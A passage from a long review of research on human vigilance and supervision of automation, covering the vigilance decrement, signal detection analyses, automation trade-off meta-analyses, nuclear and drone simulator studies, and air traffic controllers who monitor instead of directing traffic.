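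These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Many coding and office agents will still fall outside Article 14 unless someone uses them for a listed purpose.

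## Why performance falls during long monitoring

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether performance falls during long monitoring because the work is exhausting or because it is under-stimulating. The answer affects what a company should do if its drone operators miss more targets as a shift goes on. If they are exhausted, shorter shifts would give them relief, while extra tasks would tire them sooner. Under-stimulated operators need more to do, and a shorter shift would only reduce the time they spend bored. Hancock's complaint about badly designed tasks doesn't settle the disagreement, since a task can be bad because it is too demanding or not demanding enough.

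### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines as their watch went on, even though they were well trained and had good reason to concentrate. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the work of tank crews, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

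Mackworth's 1948 paper describes a test that replaced the radar screen with a blank clock face. A single hand moved around it in small equal steps, and participants had to report the occasional larger jump. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour session, then more slowly until the end. Later researchers found a similar decline with many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. On especially demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes.

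Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of this research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on how the person was doing could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The benefit of a break fits the idea that watching is exhausting, but the benefit of a telephone call fits it less well because answering a phone isn't much of a rest.

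### What makes the decline steeper

Vigilance researchers distinguish events from signals. An event is anything the watcher has to inspect, and a signal is an event that calls for a response. Every step of Mackworth's clock hand was an event, and the larger jumps were signals. For a drone operator checking photographs, each photograph is an event and each one that shows a target is a signal.

People detect fewer signals, and take longer to respond, when signals are rare. In several experiments, people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, however common signals were in the later test. People also do worse when they cannot predict when or where a signal will appear. Supervisors of reliable agents face both problems, because those agents fail rarely and unpredictably.

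The event rate matters at least as much. People miss more signals when events come quickly, and their performance usually falls more steeply over time, even when the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. One reason may be that slow, regular events allow short rests. With five events a minute, a watcher can look away for several seconds after each one without missing anything. When researchers made the timing irregular, so that people could not safely look away, performance got worse. A display that gives a supervisor too many routine updates to inspect can therefore make faults harder to catch.

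The effect of complexity is harder to predict. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. But Adams and his colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 possible sources of signals to watch and found little or no decline over several hours, although participants missed many signals throughout. Practice can also help. Fisk and Schneider trained people for several hundred trials until they could recognise the signals almost without effort, and their performance then stayed stable.

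### Missing signals or hesitating to report them

An operator who reports fewer targets may have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to report when unsure. Signal detection theory distinguishes these possibilities using both her hits (correct reports of a target) and her false alarms (reports when no target was present).

The theory assumes that every photograph gives the operator some amount of evidence that it contains a target. Photographs with targets usually give more, but a bush can look like a truck and a truck can look like a bush, so the two kinds overlap. The operator reports a target when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two kinds of photograph are for her. The criterion, c, measures where she sets her threshold. It is zero when she favours neither answer and rises as she becomes more cautious. If H is the hit rate and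 F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A proportion of 50 percent gives a z of zero, higher proportions give positive values and lower ones give negative values.

Suppose the operator's hit rate falls from 90 to 75 percent during a shift, while her false-alarm rate falls from 5 to 2 percent.

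| | Start of shift | End of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90% | 75% |
| False alarms | 5% | 2% |
| z(H) | 1.282 | 0.674 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −2.054 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.93 | 2.73 |
| Criterion, c | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Her sensitivity has hardly changed, but she has become much more cautious. If her criterion alone had moved, her hit rate would still have fallen to 78 percent, so caution explains about 12 of the 15 percentage points she lost.

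This caution may be reasonable. If she checks 600 photographs an hour and six of them show a target, the change spares her team about 18 false alarms an hour but makes her miss roughly one more target. Her employer may still prefer the false alarms and could ask her to report doubtful cases again, which she could do without a rest. With her criterion back at 0.18 and her sensitivity still at 2.73, she would catch 88 percent of targets and raise false alarms on 6 percent of the other photographs.

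One theory is that people start a session expecting too many signals, then become cautious and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. This explanation doesn't involve tiredness or boredom. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of thirty published studies that strongly supported it. The theory would apply particularly well to someone new to supervising a reliable machine, who expects trouble at first and then finds that almost nothing goes wrong.

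### Whether sensitivity falls too

Researchers began using signal detection theory to study vigilance in the early 1960s, and their early findings conflicted. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more cautious over time but no less sensitive. The same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch for brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand, and found that sensitivity fell. John Swets, who helped develop the theory, reviewed the evidence in the 1970s and concluded that greater caution was the usual result. A statistically significant fall in sensitivity was less common and amounted to about 20 percent when it occurred.

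Raja Parasuraman thought sensitivity fell when people had to compare each event with something in memory and the events came quickly. He tested this in 1979 with sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. In one version, people listened to bursts of noise and had to report any that contained a tone, so each burst gave them all the information they needed. In the other, every sound was a tone and they had to report the slightly louder ones, which meant remembering how loud the normal tone was. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, but sensitivity fell only in the group with both the memory task and the fast rate.

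A display can reduce this kind of memory demand. To notice that a drone is flying higher than usual, an operator has to remember its usual height, unless the display marks that height beside the current one.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that loss of sensitivity was much more widespread. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. The table gives the average effect sizes from Klein and Feltmate's account, with the number of conditions in brackets. Larger effect sizes mean a greater fall in sensitivity relative to the unexplained variation in people's scores.

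| What the watcher compares | Slow events | Fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Sights or sounds presented together | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Sights or sounds with a remembered standard | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Letters, digits or other symbols presented together | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Letters, digits or other symbols with a remembered standard | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

In tasks that used sights or sounds and relied on memory, sensitivity fell more when events came faster, as Parasuraman's theory predicts. But sensitivity also fell in tasks that demanded little memory, which the theory does not predict. Some of the averages, including the largest, come from very few conditions.

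Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this lost sensitivity could be an illusion, because many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. If someone with a d′ of 4 becomes cautious enough for her hits to fall from 90 to 75 percent, her false alarms should fall from about 3 in 1,000 to fewer than 1 in 1,000. But if the test contains only a hundred events without a signal, she will probably make no false alarms at either stage. Researchers would see only her hits fall, which looks like lost sensitivity. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) similarly criticize commonly used tasks for often producing too few false alarms to give reliable measures.

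Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a series of words. One group also saw lures, which were names of animals without four legs, as often as targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers calculated it from all the responses. When they used only the responses to targets and lures, which were similar enough to cause mistakes, they found that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

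This does not explain all the older evidence, because Mackworth and Taylor's participants made many false alarms in most conditions and their sensitivity still fell. Fraulini and colleagues published a reply criticising both the theory and the methods of Thomson's group. Klein and Feltmate agree that the group ignored much of the literature, and think it would be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity. They want researchers to repeat the comparison of different tasks with methods that avoid the illusion.

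People also sometimes stop watching for a while. If the drone operator spends a fifth of her time thinking about something else and reports nothing during those periods, her hit rate drops from 90 to 72 percent and her false-alarm rate from 5 to 4 percent. The formulas give a d′ of 2.33 and a c of 0.58, so she seems both less sensitive and more cautious, even though she performs as well as before whenever she is watching.

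Researchers can look for these lapses by varying how obvious the signals are. Someone who has lost sensitivity should still catch the most obvious signals, so missing those suggests a lapse. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found evidence of lower sensitivity, more caution and more lapses. When other researchers applied it to a large earlier set of results, lapses explained what had looked like lost sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a newer paper by McCarley and colleagues whose title lists changes in caution, lapses and guessing, "but not sensitivity". Recent evidence therefore suggests that performance falls more because watchers become cautious or stop paying attention than because their perception gets worse.

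### Three explanations of the decline

According to the resource-depletion account, associated with Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, watching is hard, stressful work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than people can replace it. If so, performance should decline more steeply on more demanding tasks, people should rate the workload as high, and they should recover after rest. The effects of fast events and memory demands support this account, as does the benefit of Mackworth's half-hour break.

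The main weakness of the resource account is that nobody has defined the resource. Chong and Baldwin point out that the brain's total energy use stays almost constant whether a person is working on a task or resting, so the resource is unlikely to be energy in any simple sense. The account also has trouble explaining recent experiments, described by Lupiáñez and colleagues, in which performance declined less in people who were more motivated or interested. Supporters can reply that motivated people may draw harder on what remains, but this is hard to test if researchers cannot measure the resource separately from performance.

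According to the underload account, also called mindlessness theory, watching is so dull that people stop engaging with it and turn to their own thoughts. It predicts that monotony will worsen performance and that variety will help. It easily explains the effect of the telephone call, and it could explain why people with many sources to watch showed little decline. It explains the effect of event rate less well, because a fast stream of events should be more stimulating than a slow one, but performance usually declines more steeply with the fast stream. It also doesn't explain why many people find vigilance tasks demanding and stressful.

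Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined parts of both accounts in their resource-control theory. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* sets out its assumptions. A person has a fixed amount of attention, which does not run down. Her mind naturally drifts towards her own concerns, so she needs executive control, the ability to direct her attention deliberately, to stay on the task. As this control weakens over time, more of her attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Her performance suffers only when those thoughts take attention that the task needs.

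Suppose one task needs 60 percent of an operator's attention and another needs 90 percent. If a third of her attention drifts to her holiday plans, she can still do the first task well but will make mistakes on the second. The theory can therefore explain why performance falls more on demanding tasks without assuming that her attention has run out. It also predicts that on an easy task, mind wandering will increase before performance falls.

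Some of the evidence fits the theory. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* describes a typical pattern in which errors and reports of mind wandering both increase during a task. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested the theory directly and found that executive control declined along with vigilance. But the two could decline together without one causing the other. The theory also doesn't explain why control weakens. If control weakens because it gets tired, the theory is a form of the depletion account.

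Chong and Baldwin suggest that the exhaustion and boredom accounts may describe two kinds of fatigue: active fatigue, from sustained mental effort, and passive fatigue, from having too little to do. Whether people need breaks or more activity would then depend on the job. An inspector comparing a fast stream of photographs with a remembered standard probably needs breaks, while someone monitoring four autonomous drones is more likely to need something to do.

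### Whether the decline appears in drone supervision

Supervising drones differs from watching Mackworth's clock because the operator has several kinds of work and a machine to help her. She may recover from one task while doing another. Researchers from the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested whether performance would still decline. They had 131 students each supervise four simulated drones for two hours. The drones flew themselves, and the students had about two small tasks a minute, including reporting unidentified aircraft, answering messages and checking warning lights.

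Two of the tasks involved photographs. In the easier one, students counted the green diamonds among other shapes. In the harder one, they checked that the computer had marked for attack only enemy tanks, which looked almost the same as friendly ones. The computer suggested an answer for each task, and the student had to accept or change it before time ran out, which is a form of management by consent. The suggestions were right about 87 percent of the time for half the students and 60 percent for the rest.

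Accuracy on the harder task declined, but later than it usually does in the laboratory. Among students with the less reliable computer, accuracy held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Students with the more reliable computer had a shorter dip, mostly between 60 and 90 minutes. Accuracy on the counting task held up much better in the second hour. Some of the variation may have come from the photographs rather than the students, because both groups did worse on the counting task in the same two early 15-minute periods.

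These results don't fit either older theory well. The decline was worse on the harder task and with the less reliable computer, as the depletion account predicts. But students rated their workload at only 32 to 40 out of 100 on the NASA-TLX, depending on the computer's reliability, and they were no more distressed afterwards, though much less engaged. The researchers suggest that even light work might slowly use up attention. The late recovery suggests that the students still had attention to spare. They could see the drones nearing the end of their routes and may have made a final effort.

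The students also relied less on the computer's suggestions for the tank task as time went on, even when those suggestions were usually right. The researchers think judging the computer's advice may have become an extra task, which tired students dropped. Fatigue and complacency may therefore need different remedies, since an operator can be tired without trusting the machine too much.

Having several tasks did not prevent the decline in this experiment, though it may have delayed it. Parsons and colleagues found no decline when people could act on the threats they detected, so what people do with the signals may matter too. The students were novices with 60 minutes of training. Experienced crews' performance might fall less, or they might get bored sooner.

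### Mind wandering with reliable and unreliable autopilots

Gouraud and colleagues suggested in their review that complacency might free attention for unrelated thoughts. If operators disengage because they trust the machine, an unreliable machine should keep them focused on the task. They tested this idea in a later experiment, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018).

Sixteen people watched an autopilot steer a simulated drone around obstacles in two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40 percent of its manoeuvres in one session and 7 percent in the other. Participants had to acknowledge each manoeuvre and order an emergency descent if the drone was about to hit something. About every two minutes, they filled in a questionnaire on where their attention had been, how much they trusted the autopilot and how much mental effort the task needed.

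Participants noticed that one autopilot was less reliable and trusted it less. But their minds wandered to unrelated matters about as often with either autopilot, so the lower reliability didn't keep them more alert. Across both sessions, unrelated thoughts made up 30 percent of reports in the first ten minutes and 47 percent in the last ten.

When their minds wandered, people also reported that the task needed less effort, and their pupils were slightly smaller, which is consistent with reduced engagement. Gouraud and colleagues think they may have stopped updating their picture of the task. If so, an operator whose mind has wandered may not realise that she should be paying more attention.

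The experiment is weaker evidence about safety. Participants caught about nine in ten of the autopilot's errors in each session, and the researchers did not design the experiment to show whether mind wandering caused the misses. The participants were also new to the task, and complacency might take much longer than 50 minutes to develop. Casner and Schooler's study is better evidence that mind wandering matters, because its airline pilots missed more callouts on some parts of a flight when their minds wandered.

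### Long waits and long sessions

Time on the job and time since the last task usually increase together. An operator on a quiet mission may respond slowly because she has been on duty for three hours or because she has had no task for the last twenty minutes. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the two effects.

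Twelve people watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway through. The speed, altitude, heading and flap readings moved slightly all the time. Occasionally one reading changed by a larger amount, and the participant had to say whether it had moved in the same direction as the previous large change. The wait between large changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds, and short waits were the most common. Cameras recorded the participants' eyes throughout.

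People responded more slowly after longer waits, with an estimated difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest waits. They did not become slower as the session went on, and may have become slightly faster. Neither the wait nor the time in the session had a clear effect on whether they answered correctly.

Before a change that followed a long wait, people moved their eyes less often and fixated longer on one place. As the session went on, their fixations became shorter, and they blinked more often and for longer. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, though this result was less certain. Ficarella and colleagues interpret the first pattern as disengagement and the second as falling vigilance. This fits the idea that boredom and tiredness are separate problems that can affect the same person.

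Response times did not slow over the session, but vigilance may still have declined. Ficarella and colleagues excluded trials in which people gave no answer, whereas Mackworth and most later researchers measured missed signals. A participant who missed more changes towards the end could still have a steady average response time. The break may also have restored some of the participants' vigilance.

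The researchers trained a program to predict from these eye movements whether each person's next response would be fast or slow. It was right 56 percent of the time at best, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so a system that used it to warn operators when they were drifting off would be wrong almost as often as it was right.

The effect of waiting may matter more for the design of supervisory jobs. A quarter-second delay is trivial for most drone missions, but the longest wait in this experiment was only a minute and a half. The MIT students who supervised four drones had almost no required work over four hours. If disengagement keeps growing over waits that long, an operator could be slow to respond even at the start of her shift, and shorter shifts alone would not solve the problem.

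## Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

An operator whose mind has drifted still has to take over when something goes wrong. Many researchers think that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and gives the operator less to do, but leaves her less aware of the situation and less able to recover when the automation fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. Researchers therefore call this trade-off the lumberjack effect.

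The claim that more automation makes failures harder to handle goes further than Bainbridge's warning about operators who only watch, because it applies to every increase in automation. If the claim is right and a company adds automatic route planning to drones that already detect threats, its operators should cover more ground in a normal week but cope worse when the planner stops working. The hands-on view depends on something like this claim being true.

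### The 2014 meta-analysis

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the claim in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, including Endsley and Kiris's navigation study. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation, but the tasks differed too much to put all the versions on one scale. The researchers therefore ranked the versions within each experiment, with manual control always lowest. A version ranked higher if the machine did more within one of the four stages of work, or if it took on a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

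They also ranked the results, counting two versions as tied when the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated a correlation, from −1 to +1, between automation and each result. Suppose an experiment compares four versions, which makes six pairs. If the more automated version does better in five pairs and worse in one, the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The table gives the average correlations across experiments.

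| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no link, 1 worse |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no link, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no link, 2 higher |

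The benefit when the automation works normally is the most certain of these findings. The fall in performance after a breakdown was statistically significant, but it came from only nine experiments. The fall in awareness was barely significant and the fall in workload was just short of significance, so both results are less certain. Findings on workload are also mixed in driving research. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found a poor level of workload with partial automation, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

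Ranks show the direction of an effect but not its size. A delay of one second and a delay of one minute count equally if both are statistically significant, so a company cannot use the −0.34 to predict how much slower its operators will be. The method can also miss real effects, because a small experiment with a large but uncertain difference counts as a tie.

### Why choosing the action matters

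Six of the experiments compared a machine that only gathered or analysed information with one that also helped to choose or carry out the action. In these six, the correlation between the degree of automation and ordinary performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the danger is greatest when the machine begins to choose actions.

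Their explanation is close to Endsley and Kiris's idea of passive processing. If the route planner stops working, an operator who has been choosing routes herself has already done much of the thinking she needs to take over, while one who has only received finished routes has to start from the beginning.

The figure of −0.90 calls for more caution than the explanation, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Kaber and Endsley also found, using a game of moving boxes, that awareness does not always fall when the computer helps to choose.

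The meta-analysis also found no safe middle level of automation. Each increase seemed to add some risk, and the researchers doubted simple advice such as "medium automation is best". They recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern. Slides from a 2021 talk published by the National Academies similarly advise using automation to support diagnosis rather than decisions, but warn that this reduces its benefits as well as the harm from its failures. A company might reject such advice because the step that appears to do most harm to recovery also brings a large improvement (+0.68) when nothing fails.

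### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments and Air Force staff new to the task in another. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would hold for professionals doing real work. The slides in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) list simulator studies going back to 1997, mostly from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which studies how people run nuclear plants. In another 2018 paper, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can safely predict performance in a power station from experiments with simple tasks.

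Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off with licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. Eight three-person crews each worked through four scenarios. A computerised system for following operating procedures ran at a different degree of automation in each scenario, in random order. The lowest degree was manual.

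Each scenario began with a routine test of the system that relieves pressure in the reactor. The crew opened and closed sixteen small valves over about half an hour. One failed, which left a larger relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to block the leak. A disturbance then occurred elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak or an electrical fault, during which the stuck valve could cause a rapid drop in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief system again and exposed the same fault.

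More automation did not make the crews measurably slower or worse at dealing with the valve, or measurably reduce their workload. Their awareness seemed to improve with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. But the operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop when the system did more.

### Whether the nuclear study was a fair test

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the trade-off concerns automation that breaks down or gives wrong instructions, whereas in the simulator a valve failed and the system that helped crews follow their procedures was still available. A more capable assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve.

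I think this objection is largely right about the narrow claim, though it has a cost for the people who make it.

Supporters of the trade-off also want it to apply to real accidents, many of which begin with a broken part or a false reading rather than with the automation shutting down. Endsley, who joined the dispute in 2024, accepted most of the other objections but disagreed with this one. She thought the valve failure was representative of many automation failures. The crews also lost some of their procedure system's help, because it could not continue past the stuck valve.

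The second objection is to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, operators may have understood what they had missed during it. These are good reasons to set aside the apparent improvement in awareness. However, the meta-analysis also used a loose measure of awareness, since it counted some mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness.

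Wickens and colleagues also criticize the study for discounting the operators' reports, which were consistent with the trade-off, and for not measuring performance when nothing was wrong. Without that measurement, the study could not show whether automation had brought a benefit to weigh against any harm. The operators' reports deserve some weight, but an operator who dislikes a new system might feel out of the loop and still perform well.

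The last objection is that the study had only eight crews, so a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added equivalent data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They calculated that this analysis had a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (its statistical power). This makes a large effect less likely, but a smaller one could still matter in a power station.

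The nuclear study is stronger on expertise and realism. Its crews were qualified for the job and had to handle several problems at once, although after the first scenario they had reason to expect another stuck valve. Three people working together may also catch what one would miss, so the result may not apply to somebody supervising four drones alone. If complex systems really differ so much from simple ones, results from a nuclear plant may not generalise well to other complex systems either.

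On expertise, Endsley replied that trained professionals have had many accidents with automation. She classed 58 percent of a set of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents as involving poor awareness or being out of the loop. These cases show that experts can have the problem, but not that more automation makes it more common, because the set leaves out flights on which automation caused no trouble or prevented an accident.

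The dispute then turned to what counts as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people perform, and uses three aviation events to challenge the narrow ones. Fifteen commentaries followed, but the exchange included no new experiment that met both sides' conditions: professionals, a realistic task, a measure of ordinary performance and a failure of the automation itself. Johnson still presented the trade-off as established in 2025. The trade-off is reasonably well supported for people who must suddenly resume a laboratory task by hand, but unsettled for expert crews.

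### Complacency when people have other work

People must notice a failure before they can recover from it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment on noticing failures in 1993. Participants in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand, and had to catch any engine faults that the automation missed.

For some participants, the automation caught the same share of faults throughout, either 87.5 or about 56 percent. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the constant automation caught about 33 percent of the faults it missed, compared with 82 percent for people with the variable automation. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied.

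The single-task results show that the faults were easy enough to see. With three tasks, every look at the gauges took time from steering and fuel management. Automation with constant reliability gave people little reason to keep checking the gauges, while variable reliability may have kept them unsure of the automation. Average reliability cannot explain the difference between the constant and variable conditions, because the variable automation averaged about 72 percent, which is between the two constant levels.

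*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers using automation had worse awareness than manual drivers when they were also doing something unrelated to driving. It notes that such tasks are easier to do in highly automated cars than with adaptive cruise control, which still requires the driver to attend to the road.

### Complacency and sensible checking

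Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, describe complacency as over-reliance on highly reliable automation, but this doesn't specify how much reliance is too much. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures alone cannot prove complacency, because even an operator who checks the system as often as they should will miss some. Researchers first have to work out how often the operator should check.

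Suppose a drone's fuel monitor misses one fault every ten hours on average. The operator loses 12 points for each minute a fault goes unnoticed, and 1 point of other work each time she checks the gauge. If she checks every T minutes, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average.

| Time between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Expected cost of delay, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
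| 10 minutes | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 36 | 37 |

She should look every ten minutes. More generally, if a look costs k, a minute's delay costs c and the monitor misses λ faults an hour, the best interval in minutes is

T = √(120k / λc)

If a researcher tested her with faults that appeared for only a minute, she would catch about one in ten. Her score would look terrible even though she checked often enough for the system she normally used, where checking once an hour would be complacent.

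Because of the square root, if the monitor becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes only ten times longer, or 100 minutes. An operator who cuts her checks in proportion to the failures she sees will therefore check too little. She might also never see a failure and stop looking.

By this standard, the 1993 experiment is suggestive but not conclusive. The people with variable automation caught far more faults while doing the same three tasks, so the others could have checked more. But the researchers did not establish how much a missed fault should count relative to poor steering, so we can't tell which group divided its attention better. Asking people how much they trust the machine won't answer that question either. According to the National Academies slides, trust often predicts reliance poorly, because busy people use automation they distrust and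 people sometimes do a task themselves because they enjoy it.

The calculation also needs a known failure rate. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that nobody can match an operator's reliance on an AI agent to the agent's performance without a defined baseline for that performance. An agent that keeps a memory may also behave differently from week to week, which would make last month's failure rate a poor guide to how often an operator should check today.

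### Which failures the evidence covers

"Automation failure" covers several different events, and the experiments have tested some much more than others.

| What goes wrong | Example with a drone | What the operator has to do | Main evidence here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automation stops | The route planner shuts down | Take over the task | The nine recovery experiments in the meta-analysis |
| It stays silent about a fault | The monitor does not report low fuel | Find the fault herself | The 1993 experiment |
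| It gives wrong advice | The planner suggests a route past a threat | Reject the advice | Some of the awareness results in the meta-analysis |
| It takes a wrong action | The drone turns towards the threat | Notice, stop it and correct the result | Gouraud and colleagues' autopilot experiment, and accidents |
| Something else breaks while it works | A camera jams | Deal with the fault, with the automation's help | The nuclear study |

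The meta-analysis measured recovery only after a complete breakdown, which is usually the easiest failure to notice, so its finding is mainly about how well people can do the work once they know they have to. An operator who practises flying by hand might do better after the planner shuts down but still fail to notice that the fuel monitor has gone silent, because practice with the controls does not make her check the gauge.

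A supervisor can examine wrong advice before it takes effect, but a wrong action may already have done harm by the time she sees it, as in the Tempe crash. She may also have to counteract the machine while doing its job. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots had to work out what was moving the aircraft and stop it while trying to fly. Gouraud and colleagues' participants caught about nine in ten of their autopilot's wrong manoeuvres, but they knew their job was to look for them and had no other flying to do.

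Automation can also contribute to an accident without breaking. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) gives aviation examples in which the crew lacked information they needed about what the automation was doing, sometimes even though it performed as designed. Experiments rarely reproduce this kind of event. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that tested what Skraaning and Jamieson call systemic failures, such as automation working as intended in conditions it was not designed for.

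## Whether directing agents beats watching them

Supporters of delegation and of shared work both expect an operator who gives orders to notice trouble sooner than one who only watches. A few experiments have tested this by keeping the task the same and changing what the person does, but their active groups had quite different jobs. Some people controlled the traffic or vehicles themselves, some approved a computer's proposals, and some could act on the threats they spotted. A benefit from one of these jobs might not carry over to the others, or to an operator who sets a goal and leaves the method to her drones.

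### Air traffic controllers who stop giving orders

Air traffic controllers normally direct capable agents in some detail, telling each pilot what altitude, heading or speed to fly and leaving the pilot to fly the aircraft. In the 1990s, US aviation planners proposed Free Flight, under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another, while controllers would mostly monitor.

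Metzger and Parasuraman tested this change in 2001. According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of their paper, 14 certified controllers took part (18 according to the paper's abstract). Each handled moderate traffic (11 aircraft on average) and heavy traffic (17 on average), both as a controller and as a monitor. When controlling, they had to spot aircraft on course for a conflict and give instructions to prevent it, and when monitoring, they only clicked a button to report it. The researchers used the same traffic for both roles, with the map rotated and the names changed, so neither role had easier conflicts.

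Controllers missed about 15 percent of the conflicts in moderate traffic and 65 percent in heavy traffic, and whether they were controlling or monitoring made no significant difference to either figure. But they noticed conflicts earlier when controlling, giving an average of 251 seconds' warning compared with 197 when monitoring. The whole difference came from heavy traffic, where monitors took almost two minutes longer to notice a conflict, long enough for an airliner cruising at 480 knots to cover about 16 nautical miles.

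The extra warning is valuable, but it may not be entirely due to better awareness. A controller who has to solve a conflict gains by acting early, while a small change of course is still enough, whereas a monitor who only has to press a button can wait until she is sure. This can't be the full explanation, because monitors had the same reason to wait in moderate traffic and were no slower than controllers there.

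Other measures showed less of a difference. Controllers recalled 17 percent of aircraft altitudes after controlling and 6 percent after monitoring, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They recalled fewer than 30 percent of positions in either role. Heavy traffic raised their workload, but their workload was no lower when monitoring than when controlling. Metzger and Parasuraman suggest that active controllers kept track of the traffic more easily but had the extra work of resolving conflicts.

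An earlier study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999), measured awareness more directly. Sixteen professional controllers worked four half-hour scenarios, directing traffic as usual in two and watching a recording of traffic that an expert had already directed in the other two. A new aircraft arrived about once a minute in the busy scenarios and once every two minutes in the quiet ones.

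An experimenter telephoned the controllers six times in each scenario with a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher or which would reach an intersection first. Unlike in SAGAT, the controllers could still see their screens. Willems and Truitt measured how long the controllers took to answer, assuming that someone who understands the traffic can find the answer faster.

When controllers monitored busy traffic, they took about twice as long to answer questions about the present as they did in the other three scenarios. Monitoring did not slow their answers about the future. Controllers directing busy traffic had less time to spare and took longer to pick up the phone than when they monitored it, but they answered questions about the present faster. They also remembered more aircraft correctly at the end of scenarios they had directed.

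The controllers did not notice the loss, and rated their overall awareness about the same whether they had monitored or controlled. They also rated monitoring as less work, so a company that relied on their ratings might conclude that monitoring was the better job.

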